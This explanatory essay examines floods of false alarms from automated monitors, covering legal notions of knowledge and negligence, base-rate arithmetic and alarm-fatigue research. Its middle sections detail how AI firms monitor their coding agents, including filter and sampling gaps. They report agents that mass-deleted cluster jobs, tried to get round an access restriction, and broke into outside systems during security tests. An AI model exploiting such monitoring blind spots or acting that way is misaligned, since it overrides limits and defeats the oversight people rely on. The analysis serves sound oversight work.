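# When monitors raise floods of false alarms: what an overseer has reason to know

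## Monitors, overseers and the question of blame

An automated monitor reads activity and marks items that may be a problem. Hospitals use monitors on patients, banks on payments, security teams on computer networks, and AI companies on the conversations people have with their models. Some monitors are AI systems, and some of those watch other AI systems. Each marked item is a flag, which hospital staff call an alarm and security staff call an alert. Monitors can raise far more flags than people have time to examine, and most of the flags may be false. Anyone who runs or regulates such a system has to decide when a flag gives someone reason to know of a real problem, and who is at fault when a true flag goes unanswered.

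In an invented case, a company sells access to an AI chat model, and a monitor scans the conversations for signs that a user means to hurt someone. On Monday morning a reviewer finds 400 flags in her queue. One is real, from a user who has been planning to set fire to a neighbour's house. The other 399 come from novelists, worried parents and people quoting song lyrics. The reviewer works steadily, reads 90 flags and goes home. The real one, number 312, is still in the queue. On Tuesday night the user sets the fire and two people are hurt. The company had held a record of the plan since Monday, but nobody there had read the flag.

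### From the monitor to the manager

The monitor scores each conversation and flags those that score above a threshold. In the invented company, an engineer proposed the threshold and a product manager approved it. A lower threshold improves recall, the share of real problems that the monitor flags, but it also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that check other systems' work, treats this choice as a trade-off between the losses from misses and from false alarms. One multiplies the loss from a miss by the rate of misses, does the same for false alarms, and adds the two. The loss from a false alarm includes the reviewers' time it takes up. On this Monday, precision, the share of flags that are real, is one in 400, which is unsurprising when the base rate, the share of all conversations that are real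 problems, is very low.

The flags then enter a queue, and someone decides whether they appear by score, by time of arrival or at random, and whether they expire. The reviewer, who examines individual flags, decides whether each one looks real and whether to escalate it. Her manager decides how many reviewers to employ, how long they may spend on each flag, and whether to suspend an account or call the police. An overseer is a person or organisation with the duty and the power to act on what a monitor flags. This reviewer can escalate flags but cannot suspend anybody, so the overseer here is the manager and, above him, the company.

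Microsoft's *abuse monitoring* describes a real path of this kind, for customers who use OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. Classifiers look for harmful text and images in what users send and what the models return, and assign a severity level. Another component scores patterns of use, with higher scores for more frequent or more severe harmful material and for signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Microsoft may then sample the flagged material for a further check, which another AI model carries out by default. Microsoft employees may step in when the automated check is unavailable, or when its confidence falls below a threshold in a complicated case. Once the process confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access.

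A flag on that path can be processed from start to finish without a person reading it. Some customers with sensitive data can also obtain an exemption from human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. The customer therefore partly decides who will look at a flag, well before any flag is raised.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, sort oversight work into at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight watches for patterns across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. One person can fill several of these roles. People in one layer can also pass a problem to another. For example, a reviewer who can't fix a monitor that fails to distinguish novelists from arsonists can report the problem to the engineers in the systemic layer.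 According to the framework, this kind of oversight has to be assigned deliberately. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

### Knowledge, reason to know, negligence and recklessness

Actual knowledge means awareness of the fact itself. If the reviewer opens flag 312, reads the plan, believes it and closes the flag anyway, she has actual knowledge of it. The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute drafted for US states. Under it, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists also counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. This rule is of limited help with a flood of flags, because the manager may be nearly certain that some flag in the pile is real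 while the chance that any particular unread flag is real remains tiny.

A person has reason to know a fact if she holds information that would lead someone using reasonable care to learn or infer it, even if she never drew the conclusion herself. This test comes from the Restatement of the Law of Contracts, an influential summary of American rules quoted in *Zdunek v. Thomas*. Suppose the reviewer opens flag 312, sees an address, a date and a shopping list for the fire, and sets it aside as a short story. She had enough information to conclude that someone was in danger, even though she didn't conclude it.

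An unread flag is a harder case. CLM's *Unfair Standard?*, an article for people who handle insurance claims, stresses that "reason to know" starts from facts the person actually knew and fair inferences from them, and that a jury may not ask what other facts the person ought to have known. On that reading, nobody at the company can have reason to know of the fire from the text of flag 312, because nobody had seen it. People there did know the length of the queue, the number of flags left over each evening, and what earlier flags had turned out to be, so any reason to know has to come from those facts.

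The philosopher Goldberg argues in *Should have known* that a person should have known something when others may legitimately expect someone in that role to know it, even if the evidence the person had at the time could not have supplied that knowledge. Goldberg separates this from blame. The neighbours may be right that the company should have known, even if it is an open question whether any individual there deserves reproach.

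Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. If the manager adds a new category of threat to the monitor and never asks what this did to the queue, he could be negligent. If he reads a weekly report showing that most flags go unread, understands that a real threat may well be among them, and cancels a planned hire to save money, he could be reckless. The queue may be the same length in both cases, but only in the second is he aware of the risk.

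The Code also requires a gross departure from the conduct one would expect, so a person could have reason to know of a danger, miss it through an ordinary lapse, and still not be criminally negligent. Civil negligence, the basis of most claims for damages, requires only a failure to take reasonable care. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses a formula that courts often apply to this question: a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. For the invented company, B might be the wages of three more reviewers. Htin worries that where people cannot do the checking at all, B has no sensible value and the formula no longer gives guidance.

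### The dilemma

If every flag counted as notice, the rule would have a model in commercial law. The Maine Legislature's *§1-1202. Notice; knowledge*, which enacts a definition from the Uniform Commercial Code (the standard American statute on commercial dealings), gives a person notice of a fact if they actually know it, have reason to know it, or have received a notification of it. A business can receive a notification without reading it, since due delivery to the place it holds out for such messages is enough. Applied to monitors, that rule would give the company notice of the fire as soon as flag 312 reached the queue. It would also give the company notice of the crimes reported in the other 399 flags, all of which were false alarms.

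No overseer could comply with such a rule. The reviewer would have a duty to attend to 400 flags but time for only 90, and Htin argues that a regulator who mandates a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect mandating a breach of duty. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) makes a similar point about operations, that assigning work to people as if they never tired gives false comfort.

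The rule would probably also change the number of flags, and whether it rises or falls would depend on who bears the burden of each one. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US patient-safety service, notes that developers of medical software have been reluctant to remove useless alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning. Each extra alert protects the developer but adds to the clinician's work. Clinicians who can safely ignore most alerts then start to ignore the critical ones too, which is known as alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. A company that runs its own monitor has the opposite incentive. If each flag will later count against it, the company's safest course is to raise fewer flags or stop monitoring.

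If flags in a flood never counted against a company, this company would be safe because its queue was too long to read, while a competitor with a better monitor would be liable for leaving the same true flag unread in a queue of ten. A noisy monitor would become a defence, and a cynical firm could lower its threshold until nobody could expect its staff to read the flags, then present the monitor as evidence of its diligence. The rule does rest on a sound principle. The *Model Penal Code* bases liability for an omission only on an act that the person was physically capable of performing, and the reviewer could not have read 400 flags. But the company chose the size of her team, so it has a much weaker claim to the same excuse.

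Neither rule seems workable as it stands, because each gives the same answer for all flags, although flags differ in score, detail and how often similar ones have proved true. The law of command responsibility, under which military commanders can answer for crimes by their troops, faces a similar problem with warnings. The Maine Legislature's text also contains a more moderate rule for organisations. Information counts from the time it reaches the individual handling the transaction, or would have reached them if the organisation had used due diligence. Due diligence means keeping reasonable routines for passing on significant information and following them reasonably well.

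That rule governs commercial transactions and wasn't written for monitors. Applied here, though, it makes the company's routine, where the company had choices, matter more than the single unread item. The rule doesn't settle what counts as "significant", and one flag among 400 lookalikes may not have seemed significant to anyone until Tuesday night.

### Looking, acting and causing the flood

People arguing about unread flags tend to confuse three questions, which are whether the overseer had to look, whether the overseer had to act, and who is to blame for the flood of false alarms. The answers can differ for the same flag.

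A duty to look, or duty to inquire, is an obligation to take steps to find something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) distinguishes such duties from norms of awareness, under which a person must actually have something in mind. The distinction matters here because anyone with access can decide to open flag 312, but nobody can simply decide to be aware of what it contains. Fairly weak evidence can justify opening a flag, since a look takes minutes. But looking also intrudes on privacy, because a reviewer who reads all 400 flags has read the private conversations of 399 people who did nothing wrong. Hindsight badly distorts judgments about whether a reviewer should have looked, because flag 312 stands out after the fire. A fair judge has to consider the list as it was on Monday, when flag 312 was one line among many.

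A duty to intervene requires more than a duty to look. Suspending an account or sending the police to a novelist's door does harm if the flag is false, so a flag strong enough to require a look may be far too weak to justify either step. Separately, the *Model Penal Code* allows criminal liability for a failure to act only if the law defining the offence provides for it or another law imposes a duty to perform the omitted act. Learning of the plan would not by itself create that duty.

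The power to act also matters. Gaube and colleagues distinguish monitoring from intervention, which requires authority, skill and a measure that can be taken in time. A reviewer who had read flag 312 and escalated it within the hour would have done everything her post allowed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for real human oversight, including that overseers know they may override the system, have practised on cases where it is wrong, have the relevant information when they decide, and suffer no career penalty under a throughput target for using their authority. If the manager ranks reviewers by flags closed per hour, he violates the last condition and is partly responsible for hasty closures.

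Blame for the flood concerns earlier decisions. Philosophers use Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later on, such as throwing away a manual unread. Approving a threshold that produces more alarms than reviewers can handle is similar, except that one person's decision causes another person's ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about when a benighting act is culpable. Some hold that the person must have known at the time that it was wrong, or that their ignorance must trace back to an earlier act they knew was wrong. This view would excuse a product manager who innocently never thought about the queue. Others find it enough that the ignorance came from a vice such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity. Still others ask whether the person should and could have known better, given their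 abilities and circumstances. The first view is awkward for organisations because it favours the manager who asks the fewest questions. The other two fit ordinary judgments about managers better.

In practice, the person nearest the harm often gets the blame instead. Htin calls the front-line operator a "liability sponge" who absorbs the consequences of a badly designed system, and proposes separate duties for the organisation that deploys the system and the developer that built it. The deployer would have to give people work they can do, the developer would have to show that the system is robust, and both would have to keep watching for failures after release. These proposals for how courts should interpret negligence would move the inquiry from what the reviewer did on Monday to the decisions that shaped that day's work. If the product manager lowered the threshold in March, knowing that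 the team could read only 90 flags a day, the inquiry should start with that decision.

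## Why monitors for rare problems raise mostly false alarms

A monitor can judge 99% of harmless items correctly and still be wrong about almost everything it flags. Real problems are often so rare that a small error rate on harmless items produces far more flags than the problems do. People tend to overlook this when they hear that a monitor is "99% accurate", a mistake psychologists call the base rate fallacy.

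### How the base rate limits precision

Precision depends on the base rate (b), recall (r) and the false positive rate (f). Among N items, b × N are real problems, and the monitor flags r × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N items are harmless, and the monitor flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Precision is the number of real flags divided by the number of all flags. N cancels out, which leaves:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

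Suppose a company uses AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by editing code and running commands. A monitor reads 1,000,000 agent sessions, each of them one task from start to finish. The agent violated the company's rules in 100 of them, so the base rate is 0.01%. The monitor has a recall of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 violations. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Of its 10,089 flags, 90 are real, which is a precision of 0.9%.

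The monitor is still useful, because a flagged session has a one in 112 chance of containing a violation, compared with one in 10,000 for a session picked at random. But a reviewer who opens a flagged session should expect to find nothing wrong.

Catching all 100 violations would only raise the monitor's precision from 0.89% to 0.99%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more. About half the flags are real when the false positive rate equals recall times the base rate, which here is 0.009%, or roughly one false alarm in every 11,000 harmless sessions.

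The formula also shows why a monitor can do well in testing but poorly in use. If developers test this monitor on equal numbers of violations and harmless sessions, its precision is 98.9%. It is less precise in use only because violations are rarer there. A precision figure therefore means little unless one knows how common real problems were in the data used to measure it.

A monitor's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per exchange or per session. If a monitor checks each exchange separately with a 1% false positive rate, a harmless session of 50 exchanges would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in particular sessions, so the real figure would be lower, but long sessions still give a monitor many chances to be wrong.

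### Misses, false alarms and reviewers' hours

The table shows how misses trade off against false alarms at three possible thresholds for the same million sessions, assuming a reviewer needs ten minutes per flag.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Flags | Real flags | Precision | Violations missed | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 10 | 1,682 |
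| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 1,080 | 80 | 7.4% | 20 | 180 |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 160 | 60 | 37.5% | 40 | 27 |

If the million sessions arrive every week, the low threshold needs about 42 full-time reviewers, the middle one needs four or five, and the high one needs less than one.

Extra violations take longer to find as the threshold falls. Lowering it from high to middle finds 20 more violations for about 153 more hours, or nearly eight hours each. Lowering it from middle to low finds only ten more for about 1,500 more hours, or 150 hours each. The average at the low threshold is 19 hours per violation found, which greatly understates the time needed to find each of those last ten.

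*Beyond Accuracy* describes a trade-off between losses. In those terms, the low threshold is worthwhile only if missing a violation is worse than spending 150 hours of a reviewer's time. That is unlikely if the agent ignored a formatting rule, and quite likely if it helped somebody steal customer data. A company can calculate how much review time each setting takes, but somebody still has to decide how bad a miss would be.

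The table assumes that somebody reads every flag. Suppose the team has only 180 hours. At the middle threshold, reviewers can read every flag and reach 80 violations. At the low threshold, they can read only 1,080 of the 10,089 flags, and if the flags come in random order, they should reach about ten violations. A more sensitive monitor would then make the company much worse at finding problems, even without counting the effect of repeated false alarms on reviewers' attention.

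Sorting the queue by score avoids most of that loss. The reviewers would start with the same 1,080 flags that the middle threshold would have produced, and would reach the same 80 violations. About 9,000 flags would remain unread, including ten for real violations. With the lower threshold, the company would have a record of those ten that it would not have had with the middle one, and a court might later ask what it should have done about them.

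### Severity tiers

One way to handle the flood of false alarms is to sort flags into tiers by how much harm would follow if they were true, and give each tier its own threshold and response. A possible theft of customer data might alert an engineer at night, while a minor breach of coding rules is added to a monthly count. The company can then accept more false alarms where a miss would be disastrous and fewer elsewhere.

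Severe problems are usually the rarest, though. Suppose five of the 100 violations in the example are severe, and the monitor places all five in the top tier. If it also places 0.01% of harmless sessions there, it adds about 100 false flags, and precision in that tier is under 5%. The flags that need the fastest response may therefore be among the least reliable.

The severity of a flagged harm is also separate from the monitor's confidence that it is happening. A monitor can flag a severe harm that probably isn't happening, or a trivial one that certainly is. If it combines severity and confidence into a single number, a reviewer can't tell these cases apart.

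### Triage by a second model

The company can also have a second AI model read the flags and discard those that look harmless. This filter has far fewer items to read than the first monitor, so its check can be slower and more careful. Filtering raises precision but lowers recall, because the filter discards some real problems and cannot recover any that the monitor missed. If the monitor catches 90% of violations and the filter keeps 80% of those, the two together catch 72%.

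If such a filter also discarded 95% of all flags, applying it at the low threshold in the table would leave about 504 flags, 72 of them real. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 14%, and the reviewers' work would fall from 1,682 hours to 84. That is less than half the work required at the middle threshold, though eight fewer violations would be caught.

The proportions in that example come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and in April 2026 described how it monitors its own staff's use of AI. Its filter discarded 95% of the flags from one of its monitors. To test the filter, staff inserted five transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and the filter kept four. Five cases are too few to measure the filter's recall precisely, since the result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The company also changed its filters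 regularly without checking how the changes affected recall.

People read only a small fraction of what the monitors flag in full. In February 2026 Anthropic reported roughly 10,000 flags a week from a monitor on its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. A filter removed common kinds of false alarm, and another AI tool summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. By April people were reading about 50 transcripts a week.

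The April figures also show the trade-off between misses and false alarms in practice. Anthropic had replaced a monitor that gave its verdict at once with one that reasoned in writing first. The new monitor flagged 1% of internal traffic, up from 0.3%. It caught 100% of artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour, up from 92%. But of seven internal transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour, it caught five and the old one caught six. The company accepted about three times as many flags for a clear gain on one test and no gain on the other, though seven transcripts are too few to show that the new monitor was worse. If nearly all internal traffic is harmless, the new monitor's false positive rate is also close to the 1% in the table's top row.

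Filtering has already hidden true flags from researchers. Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from Anthropic's computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later stages didn't pass them on to a researcher. Anthropic says this was probably because the filter concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour, and that the company would have liked to see these cases too. The two flags resemble flag 312 in the invented company's queue, except that software set them aside before the shortage of reviewers' time could matter.

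Companies can also sort flags by where they came from. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The same setting had switched off the logging of flags. Anthropic later had a model review the roughly 133 million exchanges, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people test a system by trying to make it misbehave. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

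Sorting by source reduced the number of transcripts to read from 1,197 to 92. This works only if the source is trustworthy, and here that was uncertain. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors during that period. A random sample of 30 from 378 transcripts has about an 8% chance of including any particular one, so the check could easily have missed such a person.

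At the largest scale, people can't do the first sort. After its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken people about 1.5 million hours at ten minutes each. It found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The scan was looking for internet access, which is not in itself a violation, so its precision can't be calculated by dividing four by 9.2 million.

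### OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. It did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from bespoke or local set-ups. The monitor uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the whole record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning and the tools it used, and gives suspicious cases a category and a severity level. It finishes this review within 30 minutes of the session's end and then alerts staff. The reported figures do not include how long people took to read the alerts.

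About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious cases such as a model coherently pursuing a hidden plan.

A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, which would take less than eight hours to read at ten minutes each. OpenAI did not have a flood of alerts at that level of severity. The reported figures don't include less severe flags, so the total could be much larger.

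The figures put an upper limit on the false positive rate. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. Even if every alert was false, the false positive rate at that level was at most about 0.005%, half the rate at the high threshold in the table. The number of alerts could be this low because the monitor is extremely good at telling harmless sessions from harmful ones, or because its threshold is high enough to miss many real problems.

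These numbers aren't enough to calculate precision or recall, because nobody knows how many violations there were. Ignoring the tests, if OpenAI had the same base rate as the example, 0.01%, there would have been 2,000 violations in 20 million sessions, and 1,000 alerts could have covered at most half of them. At a tenth of that rate, there would have been 200 violations, and at most a fifth of the alerts could have been real. The red-teaming adds to the uncertainty, because an alert on a staged attack is a correct detection but doesn't show how often alerts on ordinary work are right.

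The lack of alerts at the highest level is encouraging, but there would also be none if the monitor had missed every such case. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic, though it has some indirect evidence. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that people might not have noticed. The monitor also got a perfect score on a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says this test is easier than real monitoring in several ways.

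*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives little weight to the comparison with employees' reports. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, a monitor that matches them may still miss everything subtle. This seems right, although the additional cases the monitor found are some evidence that it does better than employees alone.

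Coverage limits recall too, since a monitor can't flag what it doesn't read. OpenAI's coverage of over 99.9% is much broader than Anthropic's for some kinds of traffic. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's disclosures, lists sampling rates of 100% for certain outputs of common coding agents, 0.2% for other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% for everything else. A monitor with 90% recall that reads 0.2% of items will catch about 0.18% of violations, assuming each violation appears in only one item. Long sessions are easier to catch because the monitor may sample them several times. The summary also describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs while outside the monitoring, which staff discovered only from the damage.

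### Why precision is hard to measure

To calculate precision, a company must know which flags were real, and it usually knows this only for flags that a person has read. Suppose reviewers at the middle threshold read the 100 flags with the highest scores and find 30 violations. Precision is 30% for those 100 flags, but only 7.4% for all 1,080. Reading 100 flags at random would give an unbiased estimate of the overall precision, but reviewers would find only about seven violations, and by chance they could easily find three or twelve.

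Recall is harder to measure because the missed violations are in sessions that nobody had a reason to open. At the middle threshold, there are 20 missed violations in nearly 999,000 unflagged sessions, or one in about 50,000. At ten minutes a session, a reviewer who picked sessions at random would need over 8,000 hours, on average, to find one. Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, and chose a substantial minority of them by methods such as random sampling that didn't depend on a model's scores. They did not find many important misses. At the same pace, they would have read a few hundred transcripts, which is enough to find a common failure but far too few to find one this rare.

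Results are also unstable when a sample contains few real problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a natural sample of 100 items with two defects, where one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Evaluators can include more defects on purpose, but they then have to reweight the results to match how common defects are in real use. Otherwise the measured precision would be far too high, as in the test with equal numbers of violations and harmless sessions.

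Because real violations are rare, developers often test monitors on artificial ones. In February Anthropic reported that its monitor caught between 91% and 100% of the misbehaviour in several sets of artificial or edited transcripts. Such figures are useful only to the extent that the test cases resemble real ones. They also covered only the monitor, because Anthropic had not tested the filter that came after it.

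The reviewers' labels can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on training environments, the practice tasks used to train its models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed flags on flawed environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Mistakes like these make a monitor look less precise than it is. A manager who trusted the labels might raise the threshold for flagging and miss more real problems. Anthropic has since been tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

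People may also disagree about what counts as a real problem. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google's prototype monitor analysed a million coding tasks, and that most of the events it flagged did not come from adversarial intent. Often the agent had misunderstood the task or was too eager to finish it. Those flags are false alarms if the monitor is meant to find hostile agents, but many may be correct if it is meant to find any agent that does things it shouldn't. At OpenAI, for example, an agent tried to get round an access restriction before complying. The company found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and rewriting them made similar incidents less frequent. A reviewer looking only for hidden plans might have dismissed that flag as a false alarm.

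GovAI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published enough for outsiders to judge how well either company's monitoring works. Its main complaint about Anthropic is that the company reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. The test with five transcripts is a small exception. GovAI wants companies to report how much of each kind of traffic they monitor, what share of realistic artificial attacks reaches a reviewer, what share of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. Shah and Flynn list similar measures for Google, namely coverage, recall and response time.

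Neither list includes precision. Leaving it out makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a dangerous agent would escape notice. But a company could do well on every listed measure while sending its reviewers a hundred false flags for each real one. To judge how a reviewer should have interpreted a particular flag, we would also need to know how many flags of that kind she had received and how many had turned out to be real.

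## What repeated false alarms do to the people who review them

A reviewer who finds that nearly every flag is false will come to expect the next one to be false too. Psychologists call this kind of alarm fatigue the cry-wolf effect. Reviewers respond to fewer flags, and when they do open a real one, they are more likely to mistake it for a false alarm. Skipping a flag looks more like a choice than misreading one does, so the evidence for each effect matters when assigning blame.

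### Matching the response to the odds

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or none.

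Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is never the best policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, even though it feels like a sensible compromise. Suppose one alarm in four is true. A person who responds to a random quarter of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time and catches a quarter of the real problems. Ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time but catches none of the problems. Responding to every alarm catches them all, though it is right only 25% of the time, and it is the best choice whenever a miss does more than three times as much harm as a needless response.

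Marking an alarm as urgent may do little to restore people's attention. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) found that an alarm's importance and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on how often students responded.

People behave quite differently when they can check an alarm before acting on it. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 participants looked after a simulated chemical plant. An alarm marked containers of product as faulty, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to send each one back for rework. Meanwhile, they did arithmetic to order supplies. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly marked 40% of good ones. The researchers kept those rates fixed and changed only the share of containers that were faulty, which moved precision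 from 10% to 90%. At 10% precision, about one container in 19 was faulty.

In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of them. Individual habits varied widely. Among the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all their alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring the alarms was reasonable under the rules, because participants lost two points for missing a real event or responding to a false alarm.

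In the second experiment, participants could open an image that showed whether a container was faulty. This took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders. Even at 10% precision, people checked almost every alarm, and they got 98% of their decisions right. Nobody ignored nearly all the alarms. In the third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, and people still checked most alarms. Participants at 10% precision went back to ignoring most alarms only when the fourth experiment added another task.

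These results suggest that false alarms alone don't necessarily stop people from checking. A reviewer of AI transcripts, like a security analyst, can usually open the record behind a flag, so she is in the same position as the participants who kept checking. If she stops, the likely cause is low precision combined with too much other work. But the experiments were much less demanding than her job, since the participants were students who worked for minutes rather than months, and each check took seconds. Their least precise alarm was also about ten times as precise as the low threshold in the earlier example of a million agent sessions, where 0.9% of flags were real.

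Checking alarms also reduced the amount of other work people completed. When half or fewer of the alarms were correct, participants who could check them completed about 61 supply orders, compared with about 75 for those who could not. A manager who rewards only completed orders would see the careful people as slow.

### Trusting the monitor's silence

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is responding to a monitor's alarms, from reliance, which is trusting the monitor when it raises none. In principle, false alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance. Manzey and colleagues found this pattern in all four experiments, although they cite other work in which false alarms weakened both.

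When people could check, they also relied less on the alarm's silence if it was slightly less accurate. In the second experiment, participants left the unmarked containers alone when the silence was right 98% of the time, but checked about 40% of them when it was right 93% of the time. With the extra task in the fourth experiment, the same change made people check only about 9%, so busy people trusted the silence more even though they had no better reason to.

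When a monitor looks for rare problems, its overseers have very little reason to doubt that the sessions it doesn't flag are fine. At the low threshold in the earlier example, only one unflagged session in about 99,000 contains a violation. Staff can be tired of the flags and still assume that everything else is fine, and reading more flags would not give them reason to think otherwise.

False alarms may also cancel the benefit of true alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports two laboratory experiments on warning sounds for drivers. In one, early warnings helped people find hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even though only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In the other, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings gave no meaningful benefit at any level of reliability. The experiments also differed in how often hazards occurred, so false alarms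 may not explain the whole difference.

### Real problems that a careful reader misses

Even people who do look can miss a target, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those at airport baggage checks. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

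Professionals seem to be affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that only about 1% of the images the radiologists read during that time showed cancer, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. That time, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible in all 15 images.

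The comparison isn't perfect. The radiologists could have been readier to label an image suspicious in the laboratory because no patient would be called back for tests. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. They acknowledge that a fully controlled test is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

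*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before saying that a target was there (their criterion), but their ability to tell targets from other items (their sensitivity) did not change significantly. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices.

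A higher criterion is often sensible. If only one flag in 112 is real, a reviewer who sees a slightly odd transcript should usually conclude that it is harmless. But some real cases also look only slightly odd, and she will close those too.

This matters for monitors because real problems can be rare in the reviewer's queue as well as in the original traffic. At 0.9% precision, violations are about as rare among the flags she reviews as cancers were among the radiologists' mammograms, so she is likely to miss some even if she reads every flag.

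Reviewers' mistakes could greatly affect the choice of threshold. Suppose reviewers read every flag but miss 30% of the real ones at the low threshold and 12% at the high threshold, where 37.5% of flags are real. These miss rates come from mammography, so they are only an illustration. Reviewers would recognise 63 of the 90 violations flagged at the low threshold and 53 of the 60 flagged at the high one. The low threshold would therefore yield about ten more violations for about 1,655 extra hours of reading, rather than the 30 more expected if reviewers made no mistakes.

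The other 27 violations at the low threshold would remain in the company's records as flags that a reviewer had opened and closed. In an investigation, they would probably look worse than unread flags, even if the reviewer had been diligent. A filter that raises precision could therefore save reading time and might also make reviewers more willing to believe what they find.

### Doubts about the low-prevalence effect

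Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of these misses happen because people who have pressed "absent" hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it again just as they notice the target. Their 20 participants looked for a tool among other objects, and half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of tools when half of the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% of displays did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

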